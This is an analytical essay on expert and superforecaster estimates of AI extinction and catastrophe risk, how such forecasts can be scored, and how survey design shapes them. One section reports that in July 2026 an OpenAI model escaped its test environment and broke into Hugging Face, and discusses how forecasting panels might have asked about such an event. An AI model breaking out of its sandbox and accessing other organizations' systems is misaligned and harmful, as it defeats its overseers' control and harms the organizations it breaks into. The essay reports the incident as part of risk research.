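Forecasters disagree far more about whether AI will destroy humanity than about what it will be able to do. Median estimates of the chance that it will destroy humanity range from 0.38% to 5% in the 2023 ESPAI and the XPT. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey ahead of a conference on existential risk, and their median was 25%.

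### Four estimates, three events

These numbers don't all refer to the same thing:

| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |
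| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

AI Impacts asked different respondents three versions of the ESPAI question, including one limited to the next 100 years, and the median for each was 5% or 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the version in the table, which is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high numbers. The question also covered "disempowerment", which could leave everyone alive. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low. The safety leaders' question was broader still, since it included nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. One of the leaders put extinction alone below 10%.

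The safety leaders had also chosen to work on existential risk, mostly because they already thought it was high. People who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard were even more worried. Before the event, their average answer to a question much like ESPAI's was 50.5%.

The XPT gives some idea of how much a broader definition can matter. Its participants also forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts put this at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.13%, four to six times their forecasts for extinction. Differences in definition could therefore explain a good part of the gap between the safety leaders and the XPT experts.

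They can't explain the eightfold gap between the two XPT groups, because both groups answered the same question. The gap was even larger in a later Forecasting Research Institute project, which brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the estimates as 25% for the "concerned" group and 0.1% for the "skeptics".

Two forecasters can disagree and both be well calibrated overall, as Ada and Ben were, if one of them knows more. But they can't both be calibrated on a set of questions where they always disagree in the same way. Suppose there were 1,000 questions on which the experts said 3% and the superforecasters said 0.38%. The experts would be calibrated if about 30 of the events happened, and the superforecasters if about four did. At least one group must therefore be miscalibrated about events of this kind. We can't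 find out which by counting human extinctions, because extinction can happen at most once.

### How much of the gap is about timing

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022, but their own answers suggest that correcting this mistake would not raise their extinction estimate to the experts' level. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

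So most of the disagreement is about what such an AI would do, and forecasts of benchmark scores don't test that. The speed of progress still matters to both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid.

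### Why quiet years settle little

Four years have passed since the XPT without human extinction, which might seem to favor the superforecasters. To see how much, suppose the risk is the same every year. If the chance of extinction over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is P, the yearly rate is

r = −ln(1 − P) / 78,

and the chance of extinction within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). For the experts' 3%, the chance within four years is about 0.16%. For the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is about 0.02%. The experts therefore gave a 99.84% chance to what happened and the superforecasters gave 99.98%, so the evidence favors the superforecasters by a factor of 1.001. At these rates, it would take about 3,200 quiet years to favor them by three to one.

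Both groups expected most of the risk to come later, which makes the early years even less informative. At a constant rate, the experts' risk would have been about 0.3% by 2030, but their median forecast was 0.02%, and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%. Both groups thought humanity was almost certain to survive until 2030, so if it does, that outcome will favor the superforecasters' forecast over the experts' by a factor of 1.0002.

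If the risk is constant over time, even the safety leaders' 25% implies only about a 1.5% chance in the first four years. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence is 2033, so many of them would presumably say that the dangerous period hasn't begun.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

The XPT's organizers wanted to reward good long-run forecasts without waiting until 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earned higher scores for better predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of experts gave 0.24%. Both are far below the medians for their full groups.

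That is weak evidence for the lower estimates. The top fifth of the experts was five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. The method also rewards knowing what other people think, so if everyone on a panel underestimated a danger, whoever best predicted those low estimates would score highest. There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make better short-run forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts decades ahead.

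A better approach is to score forecasts of smaller events that should become more likely if AI is dangerous. Several panels have made such forecasts, and the outcomes of some are now known.

### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

The AI Digest volunteers forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Epoch AI gives the volunteers' median probabilities:

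| Area | Increase | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The Brier score for the three questions with answers is 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. The volunteers expected one or two of the three ratings to increase, and all three did. Their forecasts implied a 12% chance of this if the ratings were independent, and up to 30% if they tended to rise together. The volunteers may have underestimated the risks, but three questions are too few to tell. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so they were hardly complacent about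 AI in general.

Many respondents explained the 30% forecast. A model could reach the high rating either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training. Many argued that models wouldn't develop truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models would help non-experts much, and Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met the second condition.

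OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so the volunteers had to forecast the company's decisions as well as the dangers of its models. Some expected it to delay raising a rating because doing so would attract attention. A cautious company might instead raise a rating before the evidence was clear. OpenAI also changed its framework partway through the year, so the persuasion question has no answer. A fixed test run by an outside evaluator would have avoided both problems.

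### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Biology provides the best record so far of forecasts about a specific danger. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems with experiments.

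Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it.

The epidemic forecast can't be scored until 2028, and hardly even then, but the experts' conditional forecast can be examined now. The 0.3% forecast should be an average of the risk if AI reaches that level in time and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each. The first case would contribute 1.5% times its probability, so that probability can't have been above 20%. A forecaster with these views who then heard about o3 should have raised their forecast most or all of the way to 1.5%.

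Experts probably did not. Later in 2025, the institute asked 77 people a very similar question, Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Their median was again 0.3%, although the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Most or all of these people were not in the first group, and some may not have known about o3's result. The first group may also have overestimated how much a test score would change their minds.

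The 77 people had a second task, which was to predict the result of a laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the novices tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, all of which are steps towards reconstructing a dangerous one. The forecasts and results for completing all three tasks were:

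| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in the first group and four in the second. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If AI had truly doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time.

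The forecasts were still clearly too high. The overall median of 27% implies about 21 successes among the AI users. Even if the true rate had been the 16% that superforecasters predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been only about 0.3%.

The virologists did worst, mostly because they overestimated how often novices would succeed without AI. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the actual rate, and thought AI would raise this by a third. Superforecasters were nearly right about the success rate without AI but expected AI to double it. The virologists' poor result is therefore not evidence that they overestimated AI more than the superforecasters did. The differences between the groups were also not statistically significant.

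Forecasters thus underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Other research also shows a gap between tests and practical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts. One of the laboratory trial's organizers, writing for METR (2026), says that AI showed signs of helping with individual steps in the trial.

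The trial is more relevant to the danger than the test, because someone making a virus has to do the laboratory work. But it covers only models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median probability of an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. They said their median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. They expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of only 7% with AI.

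This is close to what Cooke's method needs, because the forecasters have said how the answer to a seed question should affect the target question. But so far, scoring them on the trial would barely change the panel's estimate of the risk. Before seeing the results, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median probability of 0.18% for an outbreak, not far below the 0.3% for all the forecasters.

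### Larger harms by 2030

Two panels' forecasts about much larger harms can be scored in a few years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), "catastrophic" includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

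LEAP's panelists estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If it did happen, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

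The two panels' forecasts are hard to reconcile. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%. LEAP's experts gave about 16% to an event with a much lower death threshold. The forecasts are compatible only if nearly all of the MIT panel's risks would happen together, or if that panel was counting gradual harms that LEAP wouldn't treat as an event.

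If nothing like this has happened by the end of 2030, the evidence will favor LEAP's experts by more than five to one, assuming the 18 risks are independent. If the risks would all happen together, it will favor neither panel. This is a much better test than extinction forecasts offer, but it won't help to choose between experts and superforecasters, because they gave nearly the same probability to a harmful event, even though the same kinds of forecaster differed eightfold on extinction in the XPT.

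Some of LEAP's other risk forecasts will be awkward to score because they depend on how fast AI progresses. The FBI reported almost $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The figure for 2026 will come out in 2027, but nobody will know until 2030 which forecast to compare it with.

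### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No panel appears to have published a probability for such an event beforehand. LEAP's survey on major risks, which closed on June 10, had a question about harm, but it covered only events that caused 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The AI Digest volunteers had forecast OpenAI's rating for autonomy, not the actions of a model. Traders on the play-money prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* put the chance at 34% by the end of 2026, but they were not an expert panel, and a break-in alone wouldn't meet the market's threshold.

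The break-in therefore can't change any panel's score. Many people had warned that AI systems might escape human control, and many others had dismissed the idea, but neither group's forecasts can be scored without a probability and a date.

A useful question would have been something like "By December 31, 2026, will a developer, a victim or a government agency confirm that an AI system gained unauthorized access to another organization's computers, when no person had directed it to attack that organization?" The question refers to public confirmation because a company might hide an incident. It leaves out the model's motives because people would argue about them for months. The panel could also have given probabilities for increasingly large events, such as an incident causing $1 million, $100 million or $10 billion in damage, so that even a fairly quiet year would have produced several answers.

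A single threshold can miss an important event. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

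Panelists should also say how each answer would change their estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction from AI a 3% chance. She thinks a break-in of this kind by the end of 2026 has a 90% chance if AI is going to cause extinction and a 30% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, if the break-in happens, her estimate should become

(0.03 × 0.9) / (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.3) = 8.5%.

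If it doesn't happen, the same calculation with 0.1 and 0.7 gives 0.4%, almost exactly the XPT superforecasters' figure.

### Whether these probabilities mean anything

Some researchers object to asking for such numbers at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 ESPAI after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that some of the questions assume high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, and that most respondents probably don't do a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

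Dietterich's first point applies to only some of the questions. The ESPAI question in the table above isn't conditional on such machines existing, and its median answer was still 5%. His second point is harder to answer. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole survey and don't have to defend their numbers. But an eightfold gap remained even after the XPT's much longer procedure, so more careful thought doesn't seem to be enough.

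AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which others used to deny. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about the danger, even if they never state it. AI Impacts thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess.

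The first reason is convincing, but it only supports using the survey as a record of what researchers believe. The second depends on researchers' guesses being better than the alternatives, and nobody has shown that their guesses about extinction are.

Critics also suspect that people unused to very small probabilities say 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would say 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that many respondents gave much higher numbers, which can't all be confused attempts at tiny ones. These replies seem right, although the wording of a question can still greatly change the small probabilities people give.

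Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has a different objection. He thinks a single probability hides how little the forecaster knows. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. You might say the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But you can be sure of only one star in six sides, so the evidence supports a probability of only 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility is your ignorance.

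He suggests that experts divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. The ordinary probability is then C / (C + N). On this view, the 250-fold gap between the concerned group and the skeptics might not come from any disagreement about the evidence for catastrophe:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
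|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

Lohn made up these divisions to show what is possible, since nobody asked the participants for them. If they were accurate, the two groups should be arguing about the reasons to expect safety and about how much anyone knows.

The method has serious problems as a replacement for probability. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If both assign the remaining percentage to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign it to no catastrophe happening, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn acknowledges that such results can be strange. It is also unclear what outcome would count against an expert who claimed 99.8% ignorance, so these answers would be even harder to score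 than probabilities.

His practical advice is more useful. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. The institute's study of the concerned and skeptical groups already describes some of that evidence. The concerned participants were impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and the skeptics by how slowly sweeping changes usually happen. Forecasts about how quickly companies and governments hand over work to AI would test the skeptics' argument within a few years.

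## Which ways of asking would have produced better forecasts

Some of the AI panels' errors came from how the organizers asked their questions. The organizers chose the wording, the background facts, the answer format, how panelists could talk to each other and what would earn them money. Researchers have tested only a few of these choices on forecasts about AI and checked even fewer against outcomes, so much of the advice on running a panel is still conjecture.

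### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group's combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. They asked a second group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that group's combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the two dates were 2060 and 2164.

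The gap is hard to explain because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list some possibilities. Before the occupations question, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the tasks question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would replace people, although the question told them not to.

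AI Impacts carefully pre-tested its questions by having test respondents say aloud what they thought the questions meant, but the gap still appeared in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. A better design would ask each person both questions, show them their two dates side by side and let them fix any contradiction. We can only guess whether their final dates would be more accurate, but we would have a clearer idea of what they believed.

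ESPAI respondents also gave different dates depending on whether they were asked for years or probabilities. Those who gave years for fixed probabilities forecast a 50% chance that machines would do every task within 17 years. For those who gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, the equivalent figure was 34 years. People may have taken the fixed years as a hint that the event was decades off, though nobody has shown this. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

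In the 2016 survey, respondents asked for years expected AI to meet about 18 of the 32 milestones by mid-2026, and those asked for probabilities expected about 13. If a scorer now judged all 32 and found that AI had met 16 or more, the first group would have been closer on the overall pace. But that would be a weak reason to prefer its version of the question. Since 2022, AI has mostly progressed faster than the panels' medians, so any wording that produced earlier dates would have looked better than it would have in a slow decade.

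The choice of benchmark can make a forecast's outcome depend more on luck. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's programming question used a benchmark whose problem set changes over time, and with only 15 hard problems in a set, luck matters a good deal. A model with a one-in-six chance of a lucky score on one set has about an even chance of at least one lucky score on four sets, and only the best result counts. A fixed benchmark with hundreds of problems would have tested the forecasters' knowledge more fairly.

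### Predicting what the panel will say

LEAP's first survey described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the "slow" scenario, AI can book a family vacation, and some household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional human help. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030.

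*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published on November 10, 2025, reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a probability. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out this mistake and a smaller one, that the report overlooked that the scenario only had to be the best match of three. By December 2 the institute had corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

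A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of p. She thinks that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that a share m will choose it by mistake if it isn't. LEAP scores such answers by squared error, so her best answer is the share she expects on average:

0.9p + m(1 − p).

If she answers 23%, she believes the chance of rapid progress is 16% if she thinks m is 10%, but only 4% if she thinks m is 20%. So the published 23% could come from people with very different views of AI. We also don't know how many panelists noticed what they were being asked. LEAP dropped another question, about AI in schools, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

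Members of the public are especially likely to confuse shares with probabilities, and they make up most of LEAP's panel. In an election experiment, the Pew Research Center showed some people a candidate's projected share of the vote and others the candidate's estimated chance of winning. Both groups misjudged how likely the candidate was to win.

The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it an answer to score forecasts against. But it could have kept this advantage by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will choose "rapid", which is a yes-or-no question that can be scored with a Brier score. LEAP took this approach in its later question about whether most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

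Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, so the list had no place for someone who expected AI to stagnate. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the white paper, replied that a "best match" covers slower progress too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy's points are reasonable, but they don't show that the list had no effect on the answers. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves.

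### Out-of-date starting values

LEAP also asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist. The survey showed panelists a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put the share for November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* now uses the midpoint, 4.1%.

This changes what the forecasting error means. Most of LEAP's forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, so they seem to have underestimated how fast people would take up AI. But 4% was double the value they had seen. From the corrected starting value to 5.7%, the share grew by only about 40%. If they had expected it to double from 4.1%, they would have forecast 8.2% and been too high. They were probably too optimistic about growth, and the old starting value hid this. (The range from 1.6% to 6.6% is so wide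 that even the 40% is rough.)

It is harder to know how the correct value would have changed their longer-range forecast. The median expert expected 18% in 2030, which is 16 percentage points more than 2%, or nine times as much. Adding 16 points to the corrected value gives 20%, while multiplying it by nine gives 37%. Nobody knows whether most panelists were thinking in added points or in multiples, so the forecast can't be corrected afterwards.

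AI Digest's revenue question had a similar fault. It gave an old figure, which accounts for about half of the volunteers' error. Organizers can avoid most of this by checking every starting value on the day the survey opens and showing its date and margin of error. They should also record when each person answers. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete roughly doubled while LEAP's survey on it was open, so early and late respondents forecast from different starting points.

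### Trends and scales

On an ordinary scale, a rise from 10% to 20% is five times as large as a rise from 2% to 4%. On a logarithmic scale they are equal, because each is a doubling:

ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 20 − ln 10 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Extrapolating on a logarithmic scale means expecting the percentage to keep doubling, which would eventually take it past 100%. The log-odds scale avoids this problem and is almost the same as a logarithmic scale for small percentages.

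LEAP asked panelists to forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide, and their answers show what difference the scale makes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster gives medians of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He got these by doubling the share every year, starting from about 0.27% at the end of 2024. The expert median was similar for 2030, at 20%, but much higher for 2027, at 7.3%. For both expert medians to be right, the share would have to triple every year until 2027 and then grow by only 40% a year.

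The experts may have had a reason to expect a sudden surge followed by a slowdown, or they may have drawn a roughly straight line from almost nothing to 20%, which would pass through about 10% in 2027. The 2027 figure will show which forecast was better, making it one of the clearer tests of this kind of reasoning.

The scale mattered even more on FrontierMath. LEAP showed panelists a record score of 19% from April 2025, and the median expert forecast 75% by the end of 2030. That is a rise of 2.5 on the log-odds scale. The record had just risen by 2.4, from 2% to 19%, since December 2024, so the median expert expected a rise of about the same size to take more than ten times as long. Some caution made sense, because one jump is a poor basis for a trend, but the record had reached 94% by September 2026.

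In the XPT, extrapolating the current trend did at least as well as the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute took the 38 questions with known answers and compared the forecasts with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

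The mix of questions made both rules look better than they are, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Suppose there are 20 independent events, each with a 3% chance. The "no change" rule gives each event 0%. There is a 54% chance that none happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score and beats a forecaster who correctly gave each event 3%. If any of the events happens, the rule gets an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring.

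Predicting no change would have worked badly for AI benchmarks. On the four AI Digest benchmarks with percentage scores, it would have been wrong by 30 points on average, compared with 10 points for the volunteers' medians. Trend forecasts are much harder to beat. The XPT result is good evidence that every panel should publish a trend forecast next to its own, so that readers can see whether the experts added anything.

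It is less clear when the panelists themselves should see the trend. If they see it first, they may just copy it. I would guess that they should answer once without it, then see it and either move towards it or write down why they expect it to change. Nobody has tested this on AI questions. LEAP already shows panelists past data on a chart, where they can drag points to make their forecasts. An easy experiment would be to give half of them a chart with a logarithmic axis.

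### Whether people who say 5% mean 5%

The XPT's five quantiles, from 5% to 95%, were a better choice than the three that LEAP usually asks for (25%, 50% and 75%). Three are enough to check whether half of the outcomes fall within the middle range, but they don't require panelists to say what would surprise them one time in 20. LEAP's researchers estimate the extremes by fitting a curve to the three points, and they warn that the results may be less reliable there.

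Probabilities far below 5% are harder to elicit. In an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, one group of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Another group gave it as "1 in X", after seeing the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Bouchard reports medians of 5% for the first group and 1 in 15 million for the second, a 750,000-fold difference.

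AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that people who say 5% really believe something far smaller. Its researchers know of only one experiment that has found so large an effect, and even if others repeat the result, the lower answers may not be better. Also, if people's estimates fell sharply once they had thought about other rare events, the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the effects of advanced AI should give the lowest estimates of extinction risk, but their estimates are similar to other people's or somewhat higher.

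An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the XPT, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to switching between odds and percentages. This opinion is plausible, but no one has yet tested it by running the experiment on experts.

The experiment doesn't show that people really believed the risk was 1 in 15 million. That figure is about 57,000 times lower than the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI alone, and the superforecasters were not alarmists. Many members of the public probably have no settled number in this range, so they take one from the format and the examples. The experiment also changed the format and the examples at the same time. To separate their effects, researchers would need four groups: percentages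 with and without the examples, and "1 in X" with and without them.

Organizers could also ask panelists whether extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than a fair coin landing heads four times in a row (about 6%) or ten times in a row (about 0.1%). If someone forecasts 5% but says ten heads in a row is more likely than extinction, she has contradicted herself, and the organizers can ask which answer she wants to keep. This would show whether she meant the 5%, but it wouldn't make her forecast accurate.

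Karger and colleagues recommend that forecasters practice judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true chances and can run as many cases as they like. Real events can't provide this training quickly enough. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 0.1% chance each, and the true chance is 1%, there is a 5% chance that none of them happens and her mistake goes unnoticed. It is unknown whether skill in a simulation carries over to judging AI risk.

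### Delphi and IDEA

ESPAI respondents answered alone, once. The two best-known alternatives have experts answer, learn what the others think, and answer again.

In the Delphi method, each expert first answers a questionnaire privately. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, often with the reasons people gave. The experts revise their answers privately, and the cycle can repeat several times. They never speak to each other directly, so a famous or forceful member can't dominate. The original aim was consensus, but many Delphi panels no longer require it.

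Hanea, Burgman and colleagues warn in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that experts' answers can converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate. Accuracy seems more likely to improve if the experts see each other's reasons as well as their numbers. Because the experts can't talk to each other, misunderstandings about the question can persist through every round.

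Their own method, IDEA, allows discussion. The name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate. Each member of a varied group, typically of about ten, studies the question and answers it privately. For a yes-or-no event she gives the lowest probability she finds plausible, then the highest, then her best estimate. The bounds come first so that she doesn't fix on one number and adjust from it.
2. Discuss. The facilitator shows everyone's answers. Members compare evidence, argue about their differences and check that they understood the words in the same way. Nobody has to agree.
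3. Estimate. Each member answers again privately, and nobody else learns whose answer is whose.
4. Aggregate. The analyst combines the second answers with a formula.

Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a given date. Most people who changed their answers moved toward the actual outcome, and average Brier scores improved. People who posted more comments and read more of the shared material also had better scores.

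The improvement after discussion is encouraging but not conclusive. No group answered twice without a discussion in between, so reconsidering the question may have been enough to improve the forecasts. Members who were active in the discussion may have scored well because they were diligent, and might have done so without it. Members also became more confident after the discussion, but their confidence was not a useful sign of accuracy.

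*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIT's large expert panel used the Delphi method to rate its 24 AI risks over three rounds. The experts gave reasons, saw each other's responses and could revise their ratings. This may well have cleared up misunderstandings about the definitions, but it couldn't fix the problems with the rating scale.

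For each risk, experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome could count as catastrophic because of deaths, financial losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. Two experts could agree about the future and still give different answers if one was thinking of deaths and the other of financial losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

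I suspect the five levels also pulled the answers upward. Someone with no idea might spread her probability evenly across them, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The experts gave catastrophe more than 5% for all 24 risks, even assuming people took practical steps to reduce them. Asking separately for the probability of each outcome, such as a million deaths, would show whether the format was responsible.

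The XPT gave its participants far more opportunity to talk, but about four months of debate barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction. IDEA's participants were discussing events that would usually be settled within a year, while the XPT's were discussing the end of the century, where no result would ever show them who should have changed their mind. Another month of debate seems very unlikely to have brought agreement on extinction. For questions about next year's benchmarks, a few weeks of discussion is probably worthwhile, mainly because it exposes misreadings.

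### Taking the median

A panel can improve its forecasts by taking the median, even if no member changes their mind. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that this raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so combining people's forecasts mattered more than five times as much as which group they came from.

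Combining forecasts is the best-supported design choice, because the institute measured it against outcomes on a panel that included AI questions. It requires no new forecasts, since it can be applied to those people have already made. But it can only cancel errors that differ between people. Nearly everyone in the XPT underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks, so the median forecast was too low as well.

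Combining ranges is more complicated because, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes, averaging the distributions of well-calibrated forecasters generally doesn't produce a well-calibrated one. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each reach 70% from separate pieces of evidence. Their average is 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. The average is too cautious because it doesn't add the second forecaster's evidence to the first's.

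If two forecasters both say 70% after reading the same paper, their combined forecast should stay at 70%. Experts on AI mostly see the same benchmark results and read the same research, so an analyst should be wary of pushing their combined forecast further towards 0 or 100%. It would be better to first test any such adjustment on questions with known answers.

### Rewards when no outcome will come

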